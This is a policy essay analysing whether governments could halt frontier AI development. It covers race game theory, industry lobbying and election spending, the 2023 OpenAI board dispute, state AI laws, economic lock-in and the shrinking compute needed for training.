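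Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, use a similar structure in a report for RAND, an American research organisation. Two countries choose normal or accelerated development, and if either accelerates, both pay the cost of the added danger. Racing is the dominant strategy if

(0.5 − x) × (payoff for coming first − payoff for coming second) > shared cost

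where x is a careful country's chance of beating one that accelerates. If coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 2 and x is 30%, accelerating gains a country 0.2 × 8, or 1.6. A shared cost of 1 makes this a prisoner's dilemma and a cost of 3 makes it a trust game. No cost is high enough to make a country hold back while its rival accelerates, since it would pay that cost anyway.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues, more pessimistically, that fear of coming second can lead players to race as if there were no risk, however large the catastrophe they would share.

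These results assume that a second project adds no danger to the first. If every project could cause its own disaster, holding back would help even when the rival went ahead. Suppose each project has an independent 15% chance of causing a disaster. The total risk is then 15% with one project and about 28% with two. In the version where a pausing state builds nothing, pausing alone becomes the better choice once C is above about 2.8. So one crux is whether the first superintelligence determines the outcome or later systems are dangerous too. A state that stops alone can reduce the danger only in the second case.

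### When the race takes years

Abraham and colleagues also consider a race with many rounds, any of which might produce AGI. Between rounds, the countries earn money from ordinary progress. In the example above, with a shared cost of 1, a country gains 0.6 by accelerating in the round when AGI arrives. If there is a 90% chance that AGI will not arrive in a given round, both countries will stay careful as long as careful development earns 0.07 more per round than being the only one to accelerate. If the chance is 50%, careful development has to earn 0.6 more.

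Careful development may well earn less than accelerating, because AI companies gain so much from releasing a better model first. But countries that can monitor each other have another way to cooperate. Each can promise to develop carefully as long as the other does, and to accelerate permanently if the other breaks the deal. This works if AGI is far enough away and both countries earn more per round when both are careful than when both accelerate. That second condition is more plausible than careful development earning more than accelerating regardless of what the other country does, because a joint slowdown can save both sides money they were spending to keep up with each other.

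The threat of punishment weakens as AGI gets closer, because a country that expects the race to end next month has little to fear from punishment over the next ten years. On this model, cooperation is easier to start while both sides still think AGI is some way off.

Other choices, such as sabotage, could make the outcome worse. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a one-round game between the United States and China. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the dominant outcome is mutual sabotage.

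### The 15% risk and differing beliefs

Roussel and colleagues base their 15% risk on surveys. In one survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster on the scale of human extinction or a permanent loss of control. Those answers concern advanced AI in general, so they don't measure how much danger a state adds by racing instead of pausing.

The number also determines the size of the boost in the model, so a state that takes more risk automatically gets a bigger boost. If the risk of racing is 30%, the lower threshold falls from 1.59 to 0.58, as expected. But the upper threshold rises from 8.86 to about 21, because a reckless rival is much harder to beat. In reality, some safety measures take little time and some shortcuts save little, so risk and speed need not rise together.

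A more serious problem is that the model uses one value of C for both states. Suppose that one of two evenly matched states puts C at 5 and the other puts it at 1. The less worried state will race whatever the other does. The more worried state would gladly join a pause, but it prefers racing to pausing alone, so both race, and one unworried government is enough to prevent a joint pause. Abraham and colleagues make the same simplification, and both papers list differing beliefs as a subject for future work.

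Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost is rising, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the government safety institutes founded since 2023. These show that more people are worried, but not that leaders put C above 1.59 or any other number, since a president can fund a safety institute and still think foreign domination is as bad as extinction.

### Whether winning is worth having

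Two other papers start from the assumptions of people who want to race. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and care most about survival. They argue that these assumptions make a race extremely dangerous. A nuclear power that expects its deterrent to fail has a reason to attack its rival's data centres before the system is ready. Progress fast enough to give one state a decisive lead is also most likely to get out of control. A system able to defeat foreign armies would let the few people who control it overthrow their own government.

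Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust game. In their illustration, a joint pause is worth 10 to each state, racing alone 2, a joint race 1 and pausing alone 0. With those payoffs, a state should pause if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. They therefore think imperfect verification could be good enough.

The one-in-nine figure depends heavily on how much a state loses by pausing alone. In their table, it loses only 1 point compared with a joint race. If pausing alone were worth −20 instead of 0, the state would need to be 72% confident. Governments that fear subordination more than a race would need confidence closer to 72%.

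In the paper's example, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, and that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it and either lose control or dominate the world. A government that thinks these outcomes are equally bad will build. If an agreement reduced the 20% to 5%, the same government would wait. Its decision depends on how likely the rival is to build, which a government can influence.

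Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum revise two payoffs in their first table. They reduce the payoff for a joint race from 2 to 1, because racing leaves less time to deal with misuse, war and loss of control. They argue that much safety research consists of testing whether a model is dangerous, and that such tests are of little use if the race keeps a developer from stopping when a model fails. They then reduce the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, arguing that dominating the world might require a very large lead, which a rival could prevent by stealing the model or sabotaging the project.

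Racing alone now has the same payoff as a joint pause, 3, and the paper says that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. Racing is no longer strictly dominant, but it is still weakly dominant. If the rival pauses, the two choices have equal payoffs, and if the rival races, racing brings 1 and pausing brings 0. A state with any doubt that its rival will pause would therefore race. Trust can help only if the payoff for racing alone falls below 3, which depends on how likely the winner is to be harmed by its own system.

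They think that no rival is certain to race, and that if one state races, the other becomes more likely to. If they are right, a state that races because it considers a race inevitable helps to cause one. They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race regardless.

Katja Grace has argued for years that people call AI an arms race without checking the payoffs. In an ordinary arms race, one side can get ahead and win, but in a 2023 essay for Time she pointed out that the winner of an AI race might be the AI itself. She compared the AI race to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could cross by stepping carefully, but one person sprints because he thinks he can do it more safely than another person, who might sprint too.

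Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, distinguishes what people are doing from what is in their interest. In the paper's analogy, rival cities hurry to pull wooden horses through their gates, each afraid that another will get the treasure first, though nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or enemy soldiers. The cities' hurry doesn't show that hurrying is wise, which is a good answer to anyone who infers from the behaviour of AI companies that racing must be in their interest.

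The horse comparison doesn't show that racing is a mistake. In an earlier essay, Grace wrote that no deep economic force pulls people towards building AI that would do them far more harm than good. But a city doesn't know whether its horse holds treasure or soldiers. Suppose that treasure is worth 1, soldiers do damage worth C, leaving the horse outside is worth 0, and the chance of soldiers is 15%. The city should then leave the horse outside only if C is above about 5.7. The comparison also makes restraint look safer than it may be, because soldiers hidden in one city's horse would attack that city first, while an uncontrolled superintelligence could harm everyone, including people who had refused to build one. The thin-ice comparison is better on this point, since someone walking carefully can drown when another person runs and breaks the ice.

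Grace also observes that decision-makers' payoffs can differ from society's. Most people have little reason to care whether Meta beats Microsoft, but a researcher or investor might care a lot. Roussel and colleagues concede a similar point about governments, which their model treats as single players. The United States elects a president every four years, so a policy that is bad for the country over twenty years may still be good for the president's party. A joint pause could benefit both countries and still fail because the people who would have to agree to it expect to gain more from racing.

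## Owners, executives and political lobbying

The people who own and run AI companies could lose far more from a halt than most other citizens would. They can refuse to stop their own companies, and the argument's fourth premise is that they can also block any law requiring them to stop.

### Money, position and conviction

A person's stake in AI may be money (shares and options), position (control of a company, or a place in history) or a conviction about what AI will do. A government seeking a halt could in principle compensate a shareholder, but it is hard to see what it could offer someone who wants to be in charge. Someone acting from conviction might stop without payment if the evidence changed.

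Financial stakes are the easiest to document, but owning shares does not prove that someone acts because of them. Leading the Future, the largest political fund opposed to strict AI rules, gets much of its money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and from OpenAI's investors (Sledge, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, 2026). These donors would probably lose money in a halt, whatever their reasons for giving. When Elon Musk took OpenAI to court in spring 2026, his lawyers argued that Sam Altman and Brockman had set out to profit personally from what began as a charity (KIOS, *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*, 2026). OpenAI denied this, and the jury rejected the suit (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). Altman had told a Senate committee in 2023 that he held no equity in OpenAI.

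The same trial produced the best evidence about position. Altman testified that Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, had wanted "total control" of its planned commercial arm, at least at first. Gold and Delouya (2026), in *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI*, report that when the other founders asked Musk what would happen to the company if he died, he said he might pass it on to his children. Geo News' *OpenAI chief Altman says Elon Musk wanted control of ChatGPT maker* (2026) adds that Musk once demanded a 90% stake. This account comes from Altman, a rival whom Musk was suing. Claims that executives want a place in history have even less support, since they are mostly guesses about private thoughts.

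In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei argued that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10, and so prevent or cure most diseases. Someone who believes this will expect a halt to cause deaths that AI could have prevented. Musk, by contrast, testified that an untrustworthy person in charge of AI would be "a very big danger for the whole world". The economist Raghuram Rajan goes further in a column for Mint, suggesting that the head of each leading developer thinks only he can handle the power well. Rajan offers this as a possible motive and quotes none of them saying it.

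### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

People who doubt that anyone can stop an AI company often cite what happened at OpenAI in November 2023. At the time, a nonprofit board controlled the company. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to the commercial arm, but no investor, including Microsoft, had a vote on who ran the company.

On 17 November four of the six directors dismissed Altman, saying that he "was not consistently candid" with them. Brockman resigned in protest, and Microsoft offered both men jobs. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to follow them to Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it although he had voted for the dismissal three days earlier. Altman returned within five days, as Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* recounts,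 and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

Many of the staff had money at stake because they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. They also stood to lose their colleagues and their project over a decision that the directors would not explain in detail. Nobody knows how much each motive mattered. Their threat to leave was credible because Microsoft had promised them all jobs. OpenAI's other investors had less leverage. They could plead with the directors, but their stakes would have been worth very little if the staff left.

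Microsoft sold products built on OpenAI's models. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified in 2026 that he had feared many of OpenAI's employees would leave at once. According to Courthouse News, he tried to reassure customers, to hire Altman and Brockman, and to keep them from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk's xAI. Microsoft was therefore fairly safe either way, because it would get the staff if OpenAI collapsed and keep its partner if Altman returned. It had less control over the new board, and only one of the 14 people it suggested ever joined, according to the reporter Elizabeth Lopatto's account of Nadella's testimony.

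OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman but could not make his dismissal last, because the company's value depended on employees who could all leave at once. A board that ordered a halt against its employees' wishes could also lose them.

Helen Toner, one of the directors, testified that they acted on a pattern of behaviour related to Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, according to CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026). In a memo to the board, Sutskever described a "consistent pattern of lying", Newsday reported. Altman says he is honest. Safety was also part of the dispute. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that Altman had wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a model to skip an internal safety review, according to Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is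 Admitting Some Very Interesting*. But the directors were not trying to halt anything, and they did not order anyone to stop training.

The employees' response to an unexplained dismissal in 2023 is weak evidence of how they would respond to a pause that their managers explained and supported. OpenAI's chief executive backed the company's pauses in 2026, and the staff carried them out. The employees in 2023 could also have continued the same work at Microsoft, but in a universal halt no other employer could offer them frontier training work.

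Staff pressure does not always favour faster development. In 2026 Brockman backed out of a second $25 million donation to Leading the Future after a backlash from OpenAI employees, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

Another board reversed itself in November 2026, this time under pressure from the government. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, resigned on 12 November during a scandal over his relationship with a woman whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. Five days later, the directors said they did not intend to bring him back. They had reinstated him by 23 November, after President Trump and Vice President Vance pressed them to, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The episode suggests that a company's board would struggle to keep to a decision the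 White House opposed, although this dispute was not about a halt either.

### Why small groups lobby better

*The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), by the economist Mancur Olson, gives the standard explanation of how a few companies can defeat a large public. When a group wins a favourable law, every member benefits, including those who did nothing to help, so each is tempted to leave the work to others. In a small group, one member's share of the benefit may still be large enough to justify paying for the whole campaign, but in a large group no member's share is big enough.

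Suppose a halt would cost each of five companies $10 billion and would be worth $1,000 to each of 100 million voters. The voters would gain $100 billion in total, twice what the companies would lose. Either side can spend $50 million on a campaign that shifts the chance of a halt by one percentage point. That shift is worth $100 million to a single company, so one company would pay for the campaign alone.

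For all the voters together, the same shift is worth $1 billion, or twenty times the cost of the campaign. But a $50 gift pays for only a millionth of the campaign. It raises the chance of a halt by one in a hundred million, which is worth a thousandth of a cent to the voter who gives it. If voters consider only their own gain, none of them will give.

Olson thought that large groups could overcome free riding by offering members benefits that outsiders could not have, such as a trade union's insurance, or by making membership compulsory. His argument is weaker when taking part requires almost no effort. Voters already at the polling station can choose a candidate who promises to halt advanced AI with no extra effort, and ambitious politicians have reason to make that promise. Olson also assumed that members of the small group want the same thing, and AI companies often don't.

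### What the companies spend in Washington

The number of AI lobbyists fits Olson's argument at first sight. More than 3,500 people lobbied the federal government on AI in 2025, a quarter of all federal lobbyists and 168% more than three years earlier, according to Public Citizen's *Generative Influence*. Bloomberg Law's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* (2026) put lobbying income from AI work in 2025 at almost $130 million. *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026) reported over $53 million more for the first quarter of 2026.

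Software companies employ 30% of the federal lobbyists who work on AI, according to Public Citizen's *One in Four Federal Lobbyists Now Work on AI*. The rest work for health care, media, finance, manufacturing, defence and other industries, whose interests may differ from those of AI developers. A film studio, for example, may want stricter copyright rules, which would cost developers money.

AI developers spend less on lobbying than their critics often suggest. Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year before. The figures in their filings total only $5.79 million, and Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) attributes the difference to different accounting methods.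 Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) reports that Meta alone spent $5.9 million.

Anthropic's share was $2.11 million, or about 16 minutes of its revenue. A company facing a halt could spend a hundred times as much on lobbying and hardly notice the cost, so current spending is a poor guide to how hard the industry would fight a halt.

The totals also don't show what the companies ask for. Anthropic's filing covers export controls, children's online safety and a bill that would make data-centre companies pay electricity costs that now fall on households. OpenAI discussed safety oversight and antitrust protection for companies that share information. Such antitrust protection could remove one of the legal obstacles to a joint pause.

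### Leading the Future and its rival

Leading the Future is a network of super PACs formed in August 2025 to elect candidates who favour light federal AI rules that override state laws. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. The cryptocurrency industry's fund, Fairshake, provided a model in 2024, when it spent tens of millions of dollars to help friendly candidates in both parties and oppose hostile ones. Politicians who see a colleague lose after such spending may decide not to oppose the industry.

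Public First, which favours stricter safeguards, started a few months later. Amodei gave it $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that none of the money went to elections. The totals in the table come from NDTV Profit, and the figures for the Bores race come from *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
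|---|---|---|
| Spending in the 2026 elections | At least $54 million | More than $63 million (its own figure) |
| Candidates for Congress backed | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates who won | 41, with two races uncalled at the time | 10 |
| Spending on Alex Bores | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

Many of Leading the Future's winning candidates ran in safe seats, which makes its record less impressive than it looks. Sledge calculated just before the election that only 5% of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general-election races. The most the industry spent on such a race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and beat her in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler,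 2026).

The fund had more success in June, when Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, lost a Democratic primary for Congress. Public First had outspent the fund, so money alone does not explain the result. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the defeat of a prominent opponent did not give the industry a new ally. In Florida, the fund spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor and then supported state AI regulations that the fund's donors oppose.

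By October, Altman was saying that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Musk spent far more than both funds together, mostly on Republicans in general rather than on AI policy, but the Democrats won both chambers. El Cronista's *Elon Musk spent $474 million to keep Congress Republican* (2026) based its total on his disclosed donations, while NDTV Profit put it at more than $445 million.

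A few very rich donors paid for most of the campaign against regulation, as Olson's argument predicts. The argument does not predict that a leading developer and its chief executive would help to fund the other side. It also does not imply that the side with more money will win once voters care about the subject. Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective told NDTV Profit that members of Congress will now fear voters more than the industry's spending. He has campaigned for that result, but the losses in South Carolina and elsewhere support his claim.

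### SB 1047 and the fight over state laws

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans, be able to shut a model down, and not release one that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, while Musk supported it. After winning amendments, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

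Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, arguing that it covered only the largest models and could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed SB 53, another Wiener bill, which Anthropic endorsed. It also concentrates on the largest models but requires much less of their developers, who must publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The industry's objections therefore probably influenced Newsom more than his veto message suggested.

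| State measure | Who opposed or supported it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024) | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it | Governor vetoed it |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Trade groups opposed it, Anthropic supported it | Governor signed it |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Technology companies lobbied to weaken it | Governor signed it after winning changes |
| Utah HB 286 (2026) | The White House opposed it | Died in the state senate |
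| Colorado AI Act (2024) | xAI and the Justice Department sued | State replaced it with a weaker law in May 2026 |
| Connecticut SB 5 (2026) | A technology trade group asked for a veto | Governor signed it |

The White House told the majority leader of Utah's state senate that Republican Doug Fiefia's AI bill was "unfixable". Fiefia then unseated a state senator with 69.5% of the primary vote (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026), and he plans to bring the bill back (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). Colorado gave in before the courts ruled on the lawsuits. The privacy group EPIC said the state's new law dropped many important safety and testing requirements (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

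The industry would prefer a single federal law that overrides state laws, an approach lawyers call preemption. Companies reasonably complain about having to follow fifty sets of rules, but a weak federal law would also remove stronger state protections. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Trump responded that December with an executive order. The order cannot itself repeal state laws, but it set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones.

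In June 2026, a Republican and a Democrat in the House tried again, releasing a draft bill that would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In a joint letter, 203 state lawmakers objected. The pair's next bill, the FRONTIER Act, would have barred new state rules on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting for developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations. After the November elections, its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, rewrote that clause to let stronger state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Her Republican co-author has not yet backed the revision.

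Anthropic's support for some of the state laws in the table is weak evidence that it would accept a legally imposed halt, because none of the laws in the table would stop a company from training its next model. Developers also change their minds about regulation. In 2023, Altman asked the Senate to create an agency to license powerful models. Two years later, he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous".

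### Could lobbying stop a popular halt?

Blocking a federal law is much easier than passing one. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and a presidential veto stands unless two-thirds of each chamber votes to override it. Opponents of a law to halt AI could therefore block one with 41 senators, or with the president and 34 senators. In the new Congress, where Democrats hold 56 Senate seats, supporters of a halt would have to win over at least four Republicans even if every Democrat agreed. A Senate majority could abolish the 60-vote requirement, but removing the veto would take a constitutional amendment.

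Public support is often not enough to overcome these obstacles. In 2013 about nine in ten Americans wanted background checks on more gun sales, but a bill to require them failed in the Senate with 54 votes. By election day in 2026, two-thirds of voters thought AI would do more harm than good. That majority is smaller, and some of those voters would not want a halt.

The industry faces the same obstacles when it wants a new law, which is why state laws have survived several attempts to override them. But a state could do much less about frontier training than Congress could, because a company can train a model in a data centre in another state.

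The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that businesses tend to have most influence over matters that voters ignore. A vote on whether to halt AI would attract a lot of attention, but the drafting of definitions, exemptions and starting dates would attract much less. Suppose Congress banned training runs above a certain size, and lobbyists got the limit set just above the largest run any company was planning. Legislators could tell voters that they had halted AI, even though every company could still train its next model.

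Access to the president may help the industry more than its election spending does. Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China after months of lobbying by Huang, who had built a close relationship with him. Congress is now considering a permanent ban on selling the most advanced chips to China, and House leaders of both parties support adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. With an ally in the White House, the industry could probably block a halt that most voters wanted, perhaps for years. But Trump's term ends in January 2029, and the companies would then have to win over his successor.

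## How stopping could become harder over time

The fifth premise is that the forces behind AI do not weaken with time. Some people expect them to strengthen, so that governments might be unable in 2030 to impose a halt they could impose this year. They often call this lock-in, though they use the word for several conditions that would affect a halt in different ways.

### What counts as lock-in

A course of action is locked in only if the people involved would prefer another but earlier choices have made switching too difficult or expensive. For example, a town is locked into driving if most residents would rather take a train but earlier councils spread the houses and jobs along motorways. It is not locked in if residents drive because they like driving. High expense alone is not enough either, since governments that want asbestos removed from schools pay for the work even though it is expensive.

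Momentum is the tendency of a large system to keep growing in the same direction. This can happen while everyone involved is happy with the system, and the momentum can fade without anyone deciding to stop the system.

Expensive equipment can also look like lock-in, because an owner who has already paid for an old machine may keep running it. But this lasts only until the machine wears out, and the economist Douglas Puffert, in *Path dependence*, calls it the most trivial way for the past to shape the present. His example of a stronger effect is the width of railway track. The engineer George Stephenson copied the width of his track from horse-drawn coal lines near Newcastle. All the original track and rolling stock has gone, but over half the world's railway routes still have that width, because new wagons must fit old track and new lines must connect with their neighbours.

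The AI chips in a data centre will be out of date within several years, and the owner will then have to decide whether to buy more.

### Reactors, power stations and roads

In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist W. Brian Arthur studied technologies that improve as more people adopt them. The table gives some payoffs from one of his examples, as reproduced by Puffert. Each adopter's payoff depends on how many people have already chosen the same technology.

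| Earlier adopters of the same technology | 0 | 30 | 50 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from technology A | 10 | 13 | 15 | 19 |
| Payoff from technology B | 4 | 13 | 19 | 31 |

In Arthur's example, the first adopter gets a payoff of 10 from A and 4 from B, and so chooses A. That makes A slightly better for the next person, who also chooses it, and nobody ever tries B. After 90 adoptions, a newcomer gets 19 from A but would have got 31 if everyone had chosen B from the start. A subsidy of just over 6 would have persuaded the first adopter to choose B. After 90 adoptions of A, the subsidy would have to exceed 15. Arthur concluded that ordinary taxes and subsidies may not easily change such an outcome.

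Cowan (1990) found this pattern in nuclear power. The US Navy developed light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as a coolant, for its submarines. This gave the design a long head start when a civilian market appeared. It was entrenched by the time other designs were ready, although Cowan describes it as inferior to them.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubt that markets often get stuck with a worse technology. As Puffert explains, they argue that the owner of a better one can sell it below cost at first and recover the money later. If switching would cost more than it gained, they see nothing inefficient in keeping the old technology. Puffert replies that people often cannot tell which technology will prove better until it is too late. The point about switching costs also applies to halting AI. A government that lets development continue because it thinks stopping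 would do more harm than good has made a choice, which may be right or wrong, but it is still able to stop.

Another reason Arthur's theory fits a halt badly is that it explains why people cannot easily switch to a rival technology, whereas a halt on training would let them keep the one they have. Increasing returns might lock an economy into today's type of language model and still leave it free to stop building more capable ones.

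The historian Thomas Hughes's idea of technological momentum is closer to what people fear about AI, because it concerns growth. *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020), a summary of his 1983 book *Networks of Power*, attributes momentum partly to engineers acquiring specialised skills, factories making specialised parts, and investors' wealth coming to depend on the equipment. Hughes did not think this made the result inevitable. London, Berlin and Chicago built very different electricity systems from similar technology, partly because their local governments had different powers.

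According to Hirsh and Sovacool's *Technological Systems and Momentum Change*, American electricity companies had enormous momentum for decades and then lost much of it. Samuel Insull's Chicago company installed a 5-megawatt steam turbine in 1905 and a 208-megawatt one in 1929, and by 1972 other companies were buying 1,300-megawatt machines. Bigger turbines made electricity cheaper, people used more of it, and the extra demand justified still bigger turbines. Bankers, manufacturers, universities and even regulators benefited from the growth. But the biggest machines proved unreliable, fuel prices rose after 1973, and a 1978 law helped small producers compete. Growth in electricity use fell from about 7% a year before 1973 to about 2.4% over the next three decades.

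AI has a similar cycle, in which larger training runs produce better models and the prospect of more customers attracts funding for even larger runs. This cycle could also break if larger models stopped earning back their cost. The electricity case shows that momentum can fail, but it is weaker evidence that a government can end it on purpose, because Congress did not intend most of the 1978 law's effects.

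*Understanding carbon lock-in* (Unruh, 2000) adds the government to the cycle. When a government builds roads, people drive more, and their fuel taxes help build more roads. Cement makers, motoring clubs and tyre companies lobby for the arrangement, and citizens plan their lives around it. Unruh argues that such ties between technology and institutions kept industrial countries using fossil fuels long after they knew of the damage. He calls this condition persistent but not permanent, and Unruh (2002) suggests that escaping it may take pressure from outside the system.

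The US government has a small arrangement of this kind for AI through its share of Nvidia's revenue from H200 sales to China. A government that came to depend on such income would have its own reason to keep AI growing. The sums are currently tiny compared with ordinary tax revenue.

### Relying on the models that exist

One measure of reliance on AI is how much customers pay for it. Anthropic and OpenAI together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, they would take in about $108 billion a year, equal to about a third of 1% of US economic output (roughly $32 trillion), though many of their customers are abroad. Spending probably understates reliance, because a company may pay little for something it could hardly work without, as most do for water.

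The Pentagon says it has managed to stop using Claude. But it could turn to OpenAI and others, so its experience is weak evidence about whether an organisation could give up AI altogether.

If training were halted, people could keep using existing models. A hospital's model might eventually need an update to cover new drugs or regulations, but developers could provide one without training a more capable system. OpenAI's steady revenue after the weak debut of GPT-6.2 also suggests that customers do not need constant improvement.

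Reliance on AI would become a serious obstacle if a halt had to stop people running models as well as training them. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) proposes banning training above a set amount of computing while letting people use existing models, which he does not consider catastrophically dangerous. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that favours an international halt. If a developer had already built a catastrophically dangerous model, he explains, governments would also have to monitor what people ran on their chips. If rival states did not trust the monitoring, they might have to switch the chips off, and everyone would lose the benefits of the models they already use. So the longer governments wait, the more organisations will depend on AI, and the more likely it is that a halt would have to interrupt their use of it.

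### Growth and share prices

The economy is much more exposed to spending on AI than to revenue from it. The $720–740 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta expect to invest in 2026 is about 2.3% of US output, although they spend some of it abroad. Bank of America's upper estimate of what the largest data-centre operators will invest in 2027 would be about 3.5%.

How much that spending adds to economic growth depends on how much it increases. If it grew for a full year at the third quarter's rate of 84%, it would rise by about $330 billion, or roughly 1% of US output. The contribution to growth would be smaller because many of the chips are imported, and imports do not count as US output. If the four companies kept their spending at this year's level, that contribution would disappear. A halt that led them to cut spending would reduce growth.

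It is harder to tell how much of share prices depends on AI. At the end of 2025, seven large technology companies, most of them heavily involved in AI, made up about a third of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Much of that value came from phones, advertising and office software, which a halt would not stop. But a fall in AI shares would still reduce many people's pensions, and a president would come under pressure over it within days.

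This financial exposure to AI could produce lock-in because it results from earlier choices and makes a halt more expensive each year the boom continues. But it could also shrink without government action, as it did when Alphabet's shares fell sharply this autumn. After a crash, a halt would endanger much less wealth, and legislators who had just watched voters lose money on AI might be more willing to impose one.

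### More chips and cheaper training

The spread of AI chips creates a different problem, since a government could intend to stop training but not know where it was happening. Barnett reports that most of the world's AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centres, and that most AI chips are in the United States. But the number in smaller countries is growing rapidly through legal sales and smuggling. Chip production would be easier to monitor than chips already sold, because so few factories make AI chips.

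The number of missing chips can rise even if their share of the total stays the same. Suppose inspectors can account for 99% of all chips. If the number of chips in the world grows from 1 million to 10 million, the number missing grows from 10,000 to 100,000. Barnett estimates that training a frontier model may take between 10,000 and 100,000 chips. The missing chips would probably be scattered among many owners, which would make a large training run difficult today. But developers are working on ways to train one model across many distant sites, and they publish much of what they learn.

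Training is also becoming more efficient. Estimates cited by Barnett suggest that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The table applies both rates to a model that needs 100,000 chips today, assuming the chips do not improve and the training run takes just as long.

| Years from now | Chips needed if the requirement falls 3-fold a year | Chips needed if it falls 60-fold a year |
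|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 33,000 | 1,700 |
| 2 | 11,000 | 28 |
| 3 | 3,700 | Fewer than 1 |

One chip would be enough in less than three years at the faster rate, and in more than ten at the slower rate. A 60-fold gain every year is unlikely, and a halt might slow the gains because developers test many of their ideas on large training runs. But the range is so wide that it is hard to say how long a limit on computing would remain useful. Even at the slower rate, a model that today takes 10^25 operations to train, which is the European Union's threshold, would take less than 4 × 10^23 in three years. Regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold, and each reduction would give them more data centres to inspect, including smaller ones.

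As training gets cheaper, more people would have to take part in a halt. A halt today would have to bind only a handful of companies. If a university department could train a dangerous model, a government would have to watch thousands of organisations, and an agreement between the United States and China would cover less of the danger.

### Barnett's fifteen pathways

Barnett lists fifteen ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, rates how easily each could be reversed, and sorts them into four groups.

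| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | None | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production | People defeating the monitoring of chips |
| Limits on training | More efficient methods; new kinds of AI, or models that gain ability by running longer | Training spread across many sites; failure of restrictions on research | None |
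| Dangerous models | Building one; releasing one; releasing one that can operate without people | None | None |
| Politics | None | Dependence on AI and public support for it; changes in relations between states | Influence of AI companies; states refusing inspection; lack of enforcement |

All five pathways in the "almost impossible" column are technical. Barnett does not explain each rating separately, but the reason for these seems fairly clear, since governments that can restrict future research still cannot make thousands of engineers forget a method they have already read about.

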